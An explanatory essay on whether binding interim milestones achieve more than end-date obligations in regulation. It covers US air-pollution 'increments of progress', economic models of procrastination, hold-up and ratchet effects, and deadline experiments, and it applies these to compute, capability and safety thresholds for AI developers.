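# Binding interim milestones and end-date obligations in regulation, with their use for AI developers

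## What interim milestones and end dates are

An interim milestone is a level of progress that a rule requires or recommends before the final goal is due. An end-date obligation is a duty that a firm can breach only on one final date. For example, a law may require a plant to cut its emissions by 90% in ten years. It may set only that deadline, or it may add binding milestones in years three and six, so that an owner who has done nothing by year three is already in breach. Lawmakers who want developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to meet safety requirements face the same choice.

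The checks in years three and six can be binding, advisory or absent. A milestone is binding when failure has a legal consequence that someone other than the obliged party can trigger, such as a fine from an agency or a lawsuit by a neighbour. With an advisory milestone, the regulator publishes the figure and perhaps reports on it, but failure has no legal consequence. Without milestones, only year ten counts. *Hitting the Target?* (Hilson, 2020), a study of climate targets, points out that a milestone is not binding merely because it is in a statute. The wording has to impose a duty, with "must" or "shall", because a promise to "aim to" reach a figure is only an aspiration.

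Interim milestones affect how much the plant emits before the end date. Suppose it emits 100 tonnes a year at the start, and count each cut as in place for the whole of the year in which it falls due. An owner who cuts by the same amount every year releases 505 tonnes over the decade. An owner who changes nothing until the last year releases 910 tonnes and still meets the end date. If the regulator sets binding checks on the straight line between start and finish, a 27% cut in year three and 54% in year six, an owner who does the minimum at each check releases 613 tonnes. If the checks are set at 10% and 20% instead, that owner releases 800. Back-loading means scheduling most of the required progress near the end, and here it loses nearly two thirds of the reduction that the straight-line checks would have achieved.

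### A binding step in American air law

American air-pollution law has a plain working example of a binding step. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes guidelines for existing plants, and each state writes a plan to apply them. Among the terms for those plans in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2020) are "increments of progress", the steps that a plant's owner must take on the way to compliance:

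- submit a final control plan to the air-pollution agency
- award the contracts for the control equipment or process change, or order the parts
- start construction on site
- finish construction on site
- comply

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Model Rule—Increments of Progress* is a template for regulating waste-burning plants. An owner who needs more than a year to comply must complete all five steps for units at larger plants, but only two, the control plan and final compliance, for other units. Within ten days after each step's deadline, the owner must mail a signed notice that the step is complete. The notice for the contract step must include a copy of the signed contract.

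The Code of Federal Regulations requires interim steps in some longer compliance schedules. Its *Standards of performance and compliance schedules* requires legally enforceable increments in any schedule that runs more than twenty months past the due date of the state's plan, and extra ones where the agency needs them for "close and effective supervision". *Extension beyond one year*, which covers another kind of state air plan, sets the threshold at twelve months. Under *Schedule of compliance*, permits for wells that inject fluids underground can have no more than a year between interim dates and no more than three years in all. If work on a well takes over a year and does not divide into stages, the permit instead sets dates for progress reports, which serve as the milestones.

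Signing a contract or pouring concrete does not itself reduce pollution, so a plant can be on schedule under the American increments and still emit its full 100 tonnes a year until the new equipment starts up. That plant would fail the 27% check in the earlier example. The increments do make it hard for an owner to reach the final date with no plan and no contractor. They are also easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a contract is signed, while a 27% cut has to be measured and its starting point can be disputed.

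The control-plan date also forces owners to choose between refitting a waste-burning unit and closing it. An owner who prefers to close the unit must tell the EPA by the day the control plan is due. If the closure will come more than a year after approval of the state's plan, the owner must also enter a binding agreement by that day that names the closure date. The well rules have a similar provision for undecided operators. The permit can contain one schedule for compliance and another for shutting down, with a common early deadline for choosing between them, and a choice to shut down must rest on a firm public commitment such as a board resolution. Without such a deadline, an owner can put off both the refit and the closure in the hope that the rule is dropped.

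### Degrees of force

How strongly a binding step binds depends largely on who can act on a breach. Under the U.S. Code, any person may sue a polluter for breaching an emission standard or limitation, a term that includes "a schedule or timetable of compliance". The U.S. Code (2013) defines such a schedule to include "an enforceable sequence of actions or operations". If a schedule requires a plant to sign a contract and it fails to do so, a neighbour can therefore sue before the final limit applies. The neighbour must first give 60 days' notice to the EPA, the state and the plant, and cannot bring a separate suit if the government is already prosecuting diligently, although anyone may join the government's case in federal court. The breach must also be continuing or repeated, so the neighbour cannot sue over a single missed step that the plant completes before anyone files. Penalties go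 to a fund in the Treasury, and a plaintiff can recover at most the costs of the litigation.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* now lists one of the Clean Air Act's main civil penalties at $124,426, up from the $25,000 Congress first set. Whether a court counts a delay as one violation or as a new violation each day matters more than the figure. An owner who puts off a $50 million installation for a year and earns 5% on the money gains $2.5 million. A single fine would leave the owner most of that gain, but a fine for every day of delay would exceed it in three weeks.

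Rules differ on whether a firm must still complete a step after missing its deadline. Under the waste-burning template, an owner who misses a step has ten business days to notify the EPA, explain why, and send a plan for catching up "as expeditiously as possible", and must then report every month until the step is complete. The counterpart for commercial and industrial incinerators, also headed *Model Rule—Increments of Progress* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has only two steps and omits the explanation and catch-up plan but keeps the monthly reports. Neither provision changes the final date. Other programmes are looser and let a firm count early over-performance towards later targets (banking) or make up a shortfall later (borrowing). This works for quantities such as tonnes, but a step such as signing a contract leaves no surplus to bank.

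Finally, someone may have the power to change the schedule. An American state can give a particular plant longer than the federal guideline allows, but it must demonstrate that the plant cannot reasonably meet the ordinary schedule because of unreasonable cost, physical impossibility or another circumstance specific to that plant. The extension can last only as long as that circumstance requires. Britain's Climate Change Act lets a minister alter the 2050 target, but only on grounds that, as Hilson notes, Parliament drew narrowly to prevent changes made on political whim. If a firm wrote its own schedule and can rewrite it at any time, the schedule is advisory under the definitions above, however strong its language. Hilson concludes that binding targets generally provide certainty and accountability but reduce flexibility. A drafter can recover some of that flexibility by including a power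 to revise.

### Dates and capabilities as triggers

The ten-year limit in the plant example is a date trigger because it depends on the calendar. A capability trigger starts a duty when a model reaches a given ability or size. Most AI thresholds are capability triggers because nobody knows when a model will be able to do a particular dangerous thing.

American landfill rules work in much the same way. Rotting waste gives off gas, and once an owner reports yearly emissions of certain organic compounds at or above a threshold, the owner has 30 months to install a system that collects and controls it. For the older rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generic Compliance Schedule and Increments of Progress* set the threshold at 50 tonnes a year and required the control plan within one year, the contracts within 20 months, and the start of construction within 24. The engineering consultancy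 SCS Engineers (2021) lists the same deadlines of 20, 24 and 30 months for the plan that replaced it, which lowered the threshold to 34 tonnes for most landfills. In the Federal Register (2021), the EPA made clear that owners who were partway through their 30-month period when the new plan arrived could not restart it.

A landfill owner thus gets two and a half years after crossing the threshold, with steps spread over that period. An AI developer can cross a threshold in a single training run, and if the duty applies at once, there is no time for interim steps. Those steps would have to be tied to lower thresholds instead. The developer would have to write a plan at one level of ability, test its safeguards at a higher level, and have them working at the top level. An interim milestone for AI may therefore be a point on a scale of size or ability, with no date attached.

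A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. Laws that use such thresholds set them at a power of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros and ten times as many as 10^25. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can work out the total before training starts, from the number of chips and the days of running time, and an inspector can check it from the same records. But compute is only an indirect measure of the abilities people worry about. As training methods improve, a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay under the threshold.

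Capability thresholds are defined by the abilities that cause concern, such as breaking into a defended computer network without human help or guiding a novice through making a weapon. A developer or outside tester has to run experiments to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, and can be sure only once the model, or an early version of it, exists. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find a way to bring it out.

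A safety threshold puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that its safeguards are adequate, for instance that thieves could not copy the model or that users cannot talk it out of refusing dangerous requests. Of the three kinds of threshold, this is the closest to the American increments, because the developer must produce something by a given point, whereas compute and capability thresholds mostly trigger a duty. A rule can combine them, so that a model above a certain compute or capability line may go into use only if its developer has met the matching safety threshold. This is one way of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safeguards can keep up. Such rules mainly affect frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

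### What "achieves more" can mean

Whether binding interim milestones achieve more than an end date alone depends on the measure used. Later sections use five measures, and a design can do well on one and badly on another.

A firm meeting the final goal doesn't prove that the rule worked, because some plants would have cut their emissions by 90% anyway as old equipment wore out. The result also can't be observed until the end, so a researcher who wants to know in year five whether a ten-year rule is working has to use some other measure.

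The 505-tonne and 910-tonne paths differ in the total harm done along the way. That total matters most when damage builds up, as with gases that stay in the air for decades, or when it may pass a point of no return. Hilson cites climate tipping points as one reason to distrust a distant target on its own. The path matters much less for a harm that could happen only after the final date.

Interim targets can raise or lower the cost of compliance. Hilson distinguishes short-term from long-term cost-effectiveness, arguing that frequent interim targets can force a firm into expensive early measures, while leaving everything to the end can make the final rush excessively expensive. The owner with the $50 million installation gains from waiting, and gains more if the equipment gets cheaper each year, but not if every plant in the country needs the same few contractors in year nine. The total cost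 also includes paperwork and inspections, which the public partly pays for.

The clearest advantage of interim milestones over a bare end date is early warning. If a plant has ten years to comply and a check in year three shows that it is behind, the regulator has seven years left to act. With only an end date, the regulator may not find out until year ten. Even an advisory milestone can provide this warning if someone has to report progress against it. However, the reports can understate what firms could do. If a regulator responds to good results by tightening later targets, firms learn to hold back early progress, which economists call the ratchet effect.

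The last concern is whether the rule itself survives. If one plant is in breach in year ten, the regulator can fine it, but if every plant is in breach, the regulator has to either close the industry or move the date. Congress has more than once postponed the dates by which American cities had to meet clean air standards. Firms that expect this may under-invest together, a problem known as hold-up, because they think the regulator will relax a deadline all of them would miss. Interim checks can expose hold-up while there is still time to act, though each check also gives firms another chance to ask for relief. Hilson argues that a binding long-term target helps a policy last beyond the next election and lets industry plan its investments, but that somebody must be able to revise the target when the science changes.

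## What economic theory predicts about steps and final deadlines

Suppose a firm must do 12 units of clean-up work within three years, and each year's work costs the square of the number of units the firm does that year. Two units in a year cost 4 and four units cost 16, so rushing is expensive. The cheapest plan is 4 units a year, which costs 48 in total.

Now suppose the managers give every future cost half its real weight. In year one they choose the number of units x that minimizes x² + ½ × 2 × ((12 − x)/2)². This gives 2.4 units, with 4.8 planned for each of the other two years. In year two, they count that year's costs in full but year three's at half, so they cut the 4.8 units to 3.2 and leave 6.4 for the final year. The firm meets its deadline, but the work costs about 57. If the regulator sets a binding requirement of 4 units each year, the cost goes back to 48.

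Economists call this habit present bias. Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016), in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, define it as multiplying today's costs by a factor above one and leaving later costs unchanged. Doubling today's cost has the same effect as halving all later ones. Ordinary interest has a much milder effect. An unbiased firm that can earn 10% a year on its money would do about 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4 units in years one, two and three, and would have no reason to change that plan in year two. A biased firm gains little if its managers foresee that they will slacken in year two. It would then do about 2.6, 3.1 and 6.3 units, at a cost of about 56.

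The waste grows much faster when delay makes the remaining work harder. In one of Gravin and colleagues' examples, a student has homework that takes twice as much effort each day after the lecture. On two days out of three, working today seems to the student to take three times the effort it really does, and on the third the student sees the effort correctly. If the homework is due in a week, the expected effort is about ten times what it would have taken on the first evening. Gravin and colleagues also show that if delay never makes the job harder than it was at the start, the loss grows at most in proportion to the number of days. Whether firms are present-biased is an empirical question, and the experimental evidence concerns people. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's accounts has a reason to act as a present-biased firm would.

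### The price of a fixed schedule

The same steps do harm when the firm has a good reason to wait. Suppose a better machine will halve the cost of all work done in year three. The best path for an unbiased firm is then 3, 3 and 6 units, at a cost of 36, and binding steps of 4 units a year raise that to 40. Without the steps, the biased firm would do about 1.7, 2.1 and 8.2 units at a cost of 41, so the steps save it only 1. Binding steps prevent delay but reduce flexibility. Which effect is larger depends on how biased firms are and how quickly their costs will fall.

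Banking and borrowing reduce the extra cost of yearly steps. Banking matters when early work is cheap. If costs halve in year one instead of year three, the best path is 6, 3 and 3 units at a cost of 36. A firm that gets no credit for the extra 2 units will do 4 a year and pay 40. Banking carries little danger of delay, because the firm has already done the work. Borrowing is riskier because, without a limit, the yearly steps amount to a single end date and the biased firm's cost returns to 57. A cap on borrowing avoids most of this problem. The table gives the total cost of the 12 units. In the last column, the firm may be up to one unit behind at the end of years one and two.

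| | No steps | Steps of 4 | Steps of 4, one unit may be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased firm, constant costs | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Biased firm, constant costs | 57 | 48 | 50 |
| Unbiased firm, year-three costs halve | 36 | 40 | 37 |
| Biased firm, year-three costs halve | 41 | 40 | 37.5 |

Allowing one unit of slack reduces what strict steps save the biased firm from 9 to 7, and what they cost the unbiased firm from 4 to 1. The regulator can allow this slack without knowing which kind of firm it faces, which helps because it usually can't tell.

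A regulator may not be able to tell prudence from procrastination even after the first check. Suppose there is an even chance that, at the end of year one, everybody learns that the work so far was the wrong kind and the firm has to start again. Facing that risk, an unbiased firm would do 2.4 units in year one, the same as the biased firm, and a step requiring 4 units would raise its expected cost from 64.8 to 68. The two firms' work differs only in year two, when the unbiased firm does at least 4.8 units and the biased one 3.2.

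D'Amato and Dijkstra study a regulator that does not know whether cutting emissions with a cleaner technology will be cheap or expensive for an industry of many small firms. If the regulator fixes its policy before the firms invest in the technology, they can end up investing too much or too little, whether the policy is a tax or tradable permits. If it sets policy afterwards, it can work out the costs from what the firms did and reach the best outcome. On this model, a regulator should leave later steps open. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that each firm is too small to affect the policy by its own choices.

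### A date that everyone misses

When firms can affect the policy, a regulator that decides late gives them a reason to do nothing. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the standard account of the general problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A plan can be the best one available when a government announces it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Their example is a flood plain where it is better for society that nobody builds. If people knew the government would never build dams there, nobody would move in. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

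Kydland and Prescott assume that officials agree on their goals, understand the effects of their actions and look far ahead. An official who chooses in the second period takes what people did in the first as given and picks the best policy from there, ignoring that people anticipated this choice and acted on it. The model requires only that people can partly predict policy.

The example of 12 units of work shows how this can undo an end date. Suppose the duty falls on a whole industry and each unit is worth 12 to the public. Spread evenly over the three years, the work costs 48 and is worth 144. If the industry does nothing for two years, doing all 12 units in year three costs 144, so enforcing the law brings no net gain. The regulator would do better to require only 6 units, which cost 36 and are worth 72, because every unit after the sixth costs more than it is worth. An industry that expects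 this will wait, pay 36 instead of 48, and do half the work.

A binding check at the end of year one changes the outcome. If the industry has done nothing by then, finishing all 12 units in the two remaining years costs 72, and each unit is still worth having. The regulator can therefore credibly insist on the full amount, and 72 is worse for the industry than 48. If the regulator merely notes the shortfall, the industry can wait another year, until nobody wants to enforce the law in full.

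Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, trace the hold-up problem to time inconsistency and count the repeated delays to America's 1970 clean-air standards as a case of it. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, applied the idea to carmakers. As Puller (2006) summarises the model in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the regulator tries to force new technology into existence but can't commit to a standard and doesn't know how much the industry could achieve, so the industry invests too little. The argument's main weakness is that Yao treats the industry as a single decision-maker, while real carmakers compete and each might gain by investing when the others hold back.

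Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, shows that firms can all fail to invest without colluding. In his model, identical and very small firms each decide whether to buy cleaner equipment, and the regulator then gives every firm the same emissions limit. If most firms invest, the industry can cut emissions cheaply, so the regulator sets a tight limit and a firm without the equipment faces high costs. If few invest, the limit is loose and the equipment isn't worth buying. In general, the only stable outcomes are that every firm invests or that none does. No firm can predict which will occur, and to each firm this looks like uncertainty about the regulator. Both outcomes are possible only if all firms know exactly the same facts. Karp finds that if each firm has slightly different private information, only one outcome remains,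 and it is the best the regulator can achieve with uniform limits.

Letting firms trade their emissions allowances also removes the bad outcome. When few firms invest, allowances are scarce and expensive, so a firm that does invest can sell its spare ones at a high price. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, find a similar result when firms deliberately hold back investment to make the regulator drop a rule. An emissions tax may fail to make these firms invest, while tradable permits succeed even if the price is low and nobody trades. Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose taxing firms that don't invest and paying the money to those that do, so that each firm would rather invest than subsidise a rival. In their two-firm model, this can get both firms to invest if they compete on quantity, but at most one if they compete on price.

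These remedies all work through money because they assume that a regulator can't penalise a firm for failing to invest, since a court can't verify whether it did. Breitscheidel and Gersbach state this assumption explicitly, and research is their clearest example. A binding interim step is the simpler tool where a court can verify investment, but it isn't available where a court can't. The American increments of progress require only steps that an inspector can check. That works for a plant that buys standard equipment, but much less well for one that must first invent it.

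Doubt about a rule can also hold back investment when no firm is trying to influence the outcome. A firm that sees even odds of a court striking down the rule at the end of year one would again do 2.4 units, because the later work may never be required. *Waiting on the Courts* (2017) found that, during a legal challenge, American coal plants that were less likely to end up under the rule were less likely to install expensive exhaust-cleaning equipment. They bought emissions permits or switched to low-sulphur coal, which they could stop doing if the rule fell.

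### Binding the next regulator

Kydland and Prescott trace the failure to the lack of a mechanism to make later officials consider how their choices affect what people do now. A deadline that applies to the regulator itself can be such a mechanism. Mastrodimos (2023), in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, argues that American agencies write deadlines for themselves into their own rules partly to make a credible commitment, even though missing one invites a lawsuit. Firms that believe the agency will act on time may comply without waiting for enforcement.

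Deadlines also bind successors. An agency's new leaders can normally abandon an unfinished rule freely. If their predecessors have set a date for finishing it, they must repeal the deadline, violate it or comply with it, and complying may be the easiest. In 2001, for example, the EPA issued a rule on toxic pollutants from vehicles in which it promised a further rule by the end of 2004. By then the agency had a less sympathetic head, and it let the date pass. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and a federal court held that the agency had no discretion to ignore its own deadline. The EPA, which was not otherwise inclined to write the further rule, issued it in 2007, more than two years late. Similarly, the EPA issued its 2021 federal plan for landfills after several states obtained a court order over a deadline it had missed in 2017.

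Binding deadlines can serve any policy. On the last full day of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule under which its older regulations would expire unless officials reviewed them by set dates. The next administration repealed the rule in 2022, which shows that a determined successor can undo such deadlines. Courts also disagree about whether to enforce them, and Mastrodimos argues that most courts that do so rely on a doctrine that Supreme Court precedent doesn't support. Even when a deadline holds, the agency bound by it can't easily move to a more urgent problem.

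### What a missed step reveals

In the hold-up example, the regulator could see at the end of year one that nobody had started. Often a regulator can't see inside the firm, and then the value of a step depends on what the regulator learns from it. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a sponsor who pays a contractor for a project that needs two breakthroughs. Breakthroughs come at random, at a steady average rate while the contractor works, and not at all if he diverts the money to himself. The sponsor can see whether the project is finished, but only the contractor knows whether he has made the first breakthrough.

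If there is only a final date, a contractor who is still on the first of two stages will at some point give up. Suppose each stage takes a year of work on average. The chance of completing both is about 26% with a year left, but only about 0.5% with five weeks left. The time left has fallen to about a tenth and the chance of success to less than a fiftieth, while the money he can pocket by slacking has fallen only in proportion to the time. So he stops working well before the date, and the sponsor goes on paying.

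If the sponsor could observe the first breakthrough, she would dismiss a contractor who hadn't made it by a set date, and the threat would make him work harder from the start. When she can't, a hard interim deadline only encourages him to claim progress he hasn't made. The best contract in Green and Taylor's model has a soft deadline, a date when the sponsor asks whether the first stage is complete. If the contractor says yes, he gets a fairly short and final deadline for the second stage. If he says no, he goes on probation, and the sponsor may cancel the project at any random moment until he reports progress. If he lies, he gets a short deadline that he will almost certainly miss, and if he hides real progress, he risks dismissal with no benefit. Requiring a little paperwork to report progress even helps, because it discourages false claims.

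Several of the model's assumptions fit regulation badly. The model assumes that everyone knows from the outset that the project is worthwhile, that the contractor has no money of his own to lose, and that the sponsor can commit in advance to every term, including random cancellation. A regulator can fine firms, doesn't pay for their work, and usually can't promise to shut down an industry by lottery. In a related model with late setbacks, Feng, Westerfield and colleagues show that a sponsor who can't commit to random cancellation gives the contractor more time, which is the same commitment problem as in the flood plain example.

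Milestones are also useful when a project may not be sound. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* treats them as a cheap way to find out whether a project is any good, with the option of stopping, as when an investor asks to see a prototype. Similarly, a regulator could learn in year three that a ten-year goal is out of reach or needs a different method. The right response to a missed step would then be to change the goal, not to impose a fine.

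Who picks the date also matters. Senkov's *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) models a startup that controls what an investor learns about a two-stage project, which the investor can stop funding at any time. Neither knows at the start whether the project will succeed before a fixed final date. If the project looks promising enough, the startup offers to report only that the work is complete, or offers no reports. The startup agrees to an interim deadline, at which it will admit if it has no prototype, only when the investor has doubts, and it sets that deadline as late as the investor will accept.

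An investor who could see everything would choose an earlier interim deadline. For example, when stages last a year on average, the final date is some years away, and a year's funding costs a quarter of the eventual profit, the investor would stop about five months before the final date if the first stage were still incomplete. If a year's funding costs two fifths of the profit, the investor would stop about thirteen months before. Senkov assumes that the startup can't fake its reports and that the investor can't bring in an outside monitor. Under those assumptions, the model suggests that a milestone a firm volunteers is a sign that the other side needed reassurance, and that its date will be later than the other side would have chosen.

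### Working to the step

A binding step rewards firms for whatever the regulator can measure, so they may produce that instead of the result it is meant to indicate. Green and Taylor describe a model by Varas in which a contractor can finish sooner by doing worse work. A hard deadline works poorly in that model because the contractor can always meet it by cutting quality. They also cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports on projects, mostly in estimates and progress updates. More frequent steps lead to more false reports, and that risk pushes regulators to base steps on things like signed contracts and poured concrete rather than on results.

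Firms can also do too little on purpose to avoid tighter targets later, which is known as the ratchet effect. In the earlier case where costs are halved in year one, the best path is 6, 3 and 3 units at a cost of 36. If the regulator took the 6 units as proof that the industry could manage 6 every year, the firm would have to do 18 units at a cost of 90. A firm that expects this does 4 units a year instead, at a total cost of 40, and hides how easy year one was. Banking doesn't help, because using it would reveal that the firm could do more. One advantage of a bare end date over a series of checks is that it reveals less along the way, which gives the regulator less reason to tighten.

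The regulator could promise not to tighten later targets, but the promise is time-inconsistent, because once the firm has shown that the work is cheap, the regulator's best policy is to ask for more. This is the reverse of hold-up, where the regulator can't commit to staying strict. A law that fixes every step in advance addresses both problems, but its targets will be wrong whenever costs turn out differently than expected.

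Puller argues that competition can weaken the ratchet effect or even reverse it. In his model, the regulator announces a standard, firms spend on research that makes it cheaper to meet, the regulator revises the standard after seeing the results, and the firms then compete for customers. A single firm holds back its research because the regulator is free to revise the standard. But when several firms compete, one that gets ahead may want a stricter standard, since it will raise its rivals' costs more than its own. For example, the American appliance maker Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy rules. Under this kind of competition, a regulator that can't commit to a standard may get more clean technology than one that can.

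The model assumes that every firm knows its rivals' costs and that research spending produces predictable results. Puller also notes that the regulator may refuse to tighten a standard if doing so would drive slower firms out of business and leave the leader with too much market power. American officials had that worry about refrigerators in 1998. If firms expect the regulator to protect the slowest among them, a company that moves early can't count on being rewarded with a stricter rule.

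## Experiments on people working to deadlines

If binding interim deadlines reduce procrastination, people should do better work with several deadlines than with one. Apart from one retracted paper, randomised experiments show little or no gain from added deadlines, and in some of them people with added deadlines did worse. The retracted paper, Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), was the standard evidence for a gain for more than twenty years. *Psychological Science* retracted it on 2 September 2026, after two economists failed to reproduce one of its main experiments and other researchers found signs of data tampering.

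### The retracted study

Ariely and Wertenbroch recruited 60 students to proofread three texts of about ten pages, each with 100 planted errors. A student earned 10 cents for every error found and lost a dollar for every day a text was late. Twenty students had to hand in one text a week for three weeks. Another twenty could hand in all three on the last day, and the rest chose their own dates within the three weeks and paid the same penalty for missing them.

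According to the paper, students with weekly deadlines did best on every measure. They found 136.1 of the 300 errors on average, compared with 71.1 for students with only a final deadline. They also handed in their work with less delay and earned more. Students who chose their own deadlines came in between on all three measures.

A second experiment involved 99 professionals in two sections of an executive course. Everybody wrote three short papers and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late. One section was given evenly spaced deadlines, and students in the other chose their own. Final grades averaged 88.8 with imposed deadlines and just under 86 with chosen ones. Students who spread out their own deadlines reportedly did about as well as those with imposed ones, which suggested that the spacing mattered more than who set the dates.

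Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined the proofreading data, which had come from Ariely's email account in 2006. In the group with only an end date, 18 of the 20 students matched another student exactly in the number of errors found in each of the three texts, and the matching students' identification numbers were always ten apart. Students who did well on one text were hardly more likely to do well on the next. The gap between 136 and 71 errors is also about 2.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), compared with about 1.8 for the gap in height between men and women.

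In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), Simonsohn and colleagues found a different problem in the course data. A simple average of five marks reproduces every final grade in the section with imposed dates, but only 36 of 49 in the section where students set their own. The remaining 13 grades differ from this average by whole numbers, and 12 of the 13 differences favour the original paper's hypothesis. When they replaced the 13 grades with the calculated ones, students who had spread out their own dates averaged 84.9, well below the section with imposed dates.

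That correction leaves the overall gap between the two sections, but the gap is weak evidence. Each section had a single set of rules, so any other difference between the two classes could explain it. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, also pointed out that the gain was significant for the final grades but not for the three papers that had the deadlines. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, now accepts that much or all of the data is false. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) quotes Ariely's advice to anyone who had relied on the finding: "whatever you believed in it, believe it less".

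### Repeating the proofreading experiment

The same two economists repeated the proofreading experiment in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025), with 124 new participants from a university's participant pool and double the pay and late penalty. The original instructions no longer existed, so they rebuilt the task on a computer. The three kinds of deadline made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or earnings. The F-statistics, which compare differences between groups with differences within them, were between 0.18 and 0.35, and would have had to exceed about 3.07 to be statistically significant.

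All 60 students in the 2002 data handed in all three texts, but only about two in five of the replication's participants did. People with weekly dates submitted 52% of their texts, slightly more than the other groups. In a nearly identical run with 120 people the year before, the group with weekly dates submitted the fewest, according to a 2024 draft of the replication. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

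Hyndman and Bisin calculated their group sizes to detect the effects in the 2002 data, which were implausibly large. With about 41 people per group, the experiment would miss a real difference of under 0.4 standard deviations more often than it detected one. The replication therefore rules out anything like a doubling of performance, but not a modest benefit.

Hyndman and Bisin concluded that intermediate deadlines lead people to finish tasks earlier but don't improve the work. Finishing earlier has no value for a proofreader, but it can be very valuable when a plant pollutes until it complies.

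People also asked for deadlines that didn't help them. About nine in ten of the participants who could set their own dates chose binding ones before the end, on average 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days early. Wertenbroch argues that the demand for such deadlines is real and that later research on saving and smoking supports this. It is less clear that people choose them to guard against their own procrastination. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, modeled a task that takes a random amount of effort each day, with the same odds every day. In that model, even a person who knows she is present-biased never wants an earlier deadline. The students who set one either don't fit the model or expect busier days ahead.

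### Steps that people cannot make up

In the proofreading experiments, a late text still earned money, less the penalty, but in Bisin and Hyndman's field experiment students could not submit a task after its deadline. Students had two weeks to alphabetize three lists of 150 or 200 random character strings, at $15 a list, and had to finish each list within two hours of opening it. Of 197 students, 61 had only the end date, 69 had evenly spaced deadlines, and 67 could choose their own.

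The added deadlines did not increase the number of lists that students completed. In their later paper, Hyndman and Bisin describe the results as worse with deadlines than without. They attribute this to students waiting until each date was close, underestimating how hard the task was, and running out of time. A student with only the end date could make the same mistake in week one and still finish in week two.

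Bisin and Hyndman also gave 81 other students a single list and one week to complete it. They used the timing of all the students' work to estimate how present-biased the students were. About 30% were biased. These students put off a single task heavily, but with three similar tasks their timing was almost the same as everyone else's. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that repeated work prompts people to plan. If so, the students with three lists were already procrastinating little, and the extra dates only took away flexibility. But the estimates depend on the model of how effort varies. When Bisin and Hyndman counted students' failed attempts as well as completed lists, the estimated bias on the single task fell by half.

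*Field and online experiments on self-control* (Burger, Charness and Lynham, 2011) used a much longer task. Students had five weeks to log 75 hours of study in a particular place, and earned $95 if they succeeded and nothing if they didn't. Some only had to reach the final total, while others also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Over 60% of the students with only the final total succeeded, compared with about 40% of those with the weekly minimum.

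The usual argument for subgoals, such as a weekly minimum, is that they stop people from promising to catch up later. Some taxi drivers work to a daily earnings target for this reason, although a weekly target would let them go home early on slow days and work longer on busy ones. In Burger and colleagues' experiment, the option of catching up helped people more than the discipline did. An earlier version, Burger, Charness and Lynham's *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (2010), reported only that regular deadlines neither reduced procrastination nor increased completion, so the lack of benefit is more certain than the size of the harm.

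Both experiments combined strict steps with all-or-nothing pay, so participants who missed one step lost all their pay. The American increments of progress are milder, because an owner can still complete one late. The results are therefore strongest as evidence against rules under which one missed step ends the whole project. They also fit the earlier calculation, in which a little slack removed most of the disadvantage of strict steps.

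### Marks or only feedback

Programming courses come closest to testing binding milestones against advisory ones, because some teachers attach marks to an early deadline and others offer only feedback. Gao and Sakhnini (2025), in *Reducing Procrastination on Programming Assignments via Optional Early Feedback*, studied feedback without marks in a fourth-year course on artificial intelligence. The course had four assignments, each open for three weeks. In one semester, 239 students had only the final deadline for each assignment. In the next, 145 students also had optional deadlines at the end of weeks one and two. Students who met an optional deadline saw the results of extra automated tests, which were not available later.

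With the early deadlines, the share of students who first submitted something in the first two weeks rose from between 13% and 23%, depending on the assignment, to between 44% and 53%. Grades hardly changed, and differed significantly between the semesters only on the third assignment, whose topic had changed. Median grades were already between 85% and 100% without the early deadlines, which left little room for improvement.

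On three of the four assignments, students who used an early deadline got better grades than classmates who didn't. But when Gao and Sakhnini compared the same student's work with and without an early deadline, the difference disappeared. Stronger students were probably the ones using the extra dates. Denny and colleagues (2021), whose work Gao and Sakhnini summarise, had the same difficulty in an introductory course. They showed students who submitted early how many tests their code passed. These students scored higher, but they had chosen to submit early.

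Shaffer and Kazerouni (2021) made early deadlines worth up to 10% of the project grade in a third-year course. Gao and Sakhnini report that late submissions fell and project grades rose, as did the stronger students' course grades. They suspect the marks made the difference. A student who ignored such a deadline lost at most a tenth of the project grade and could still hand in the project, so the deadline was binding but carried a small penalty and left the final duty intact.

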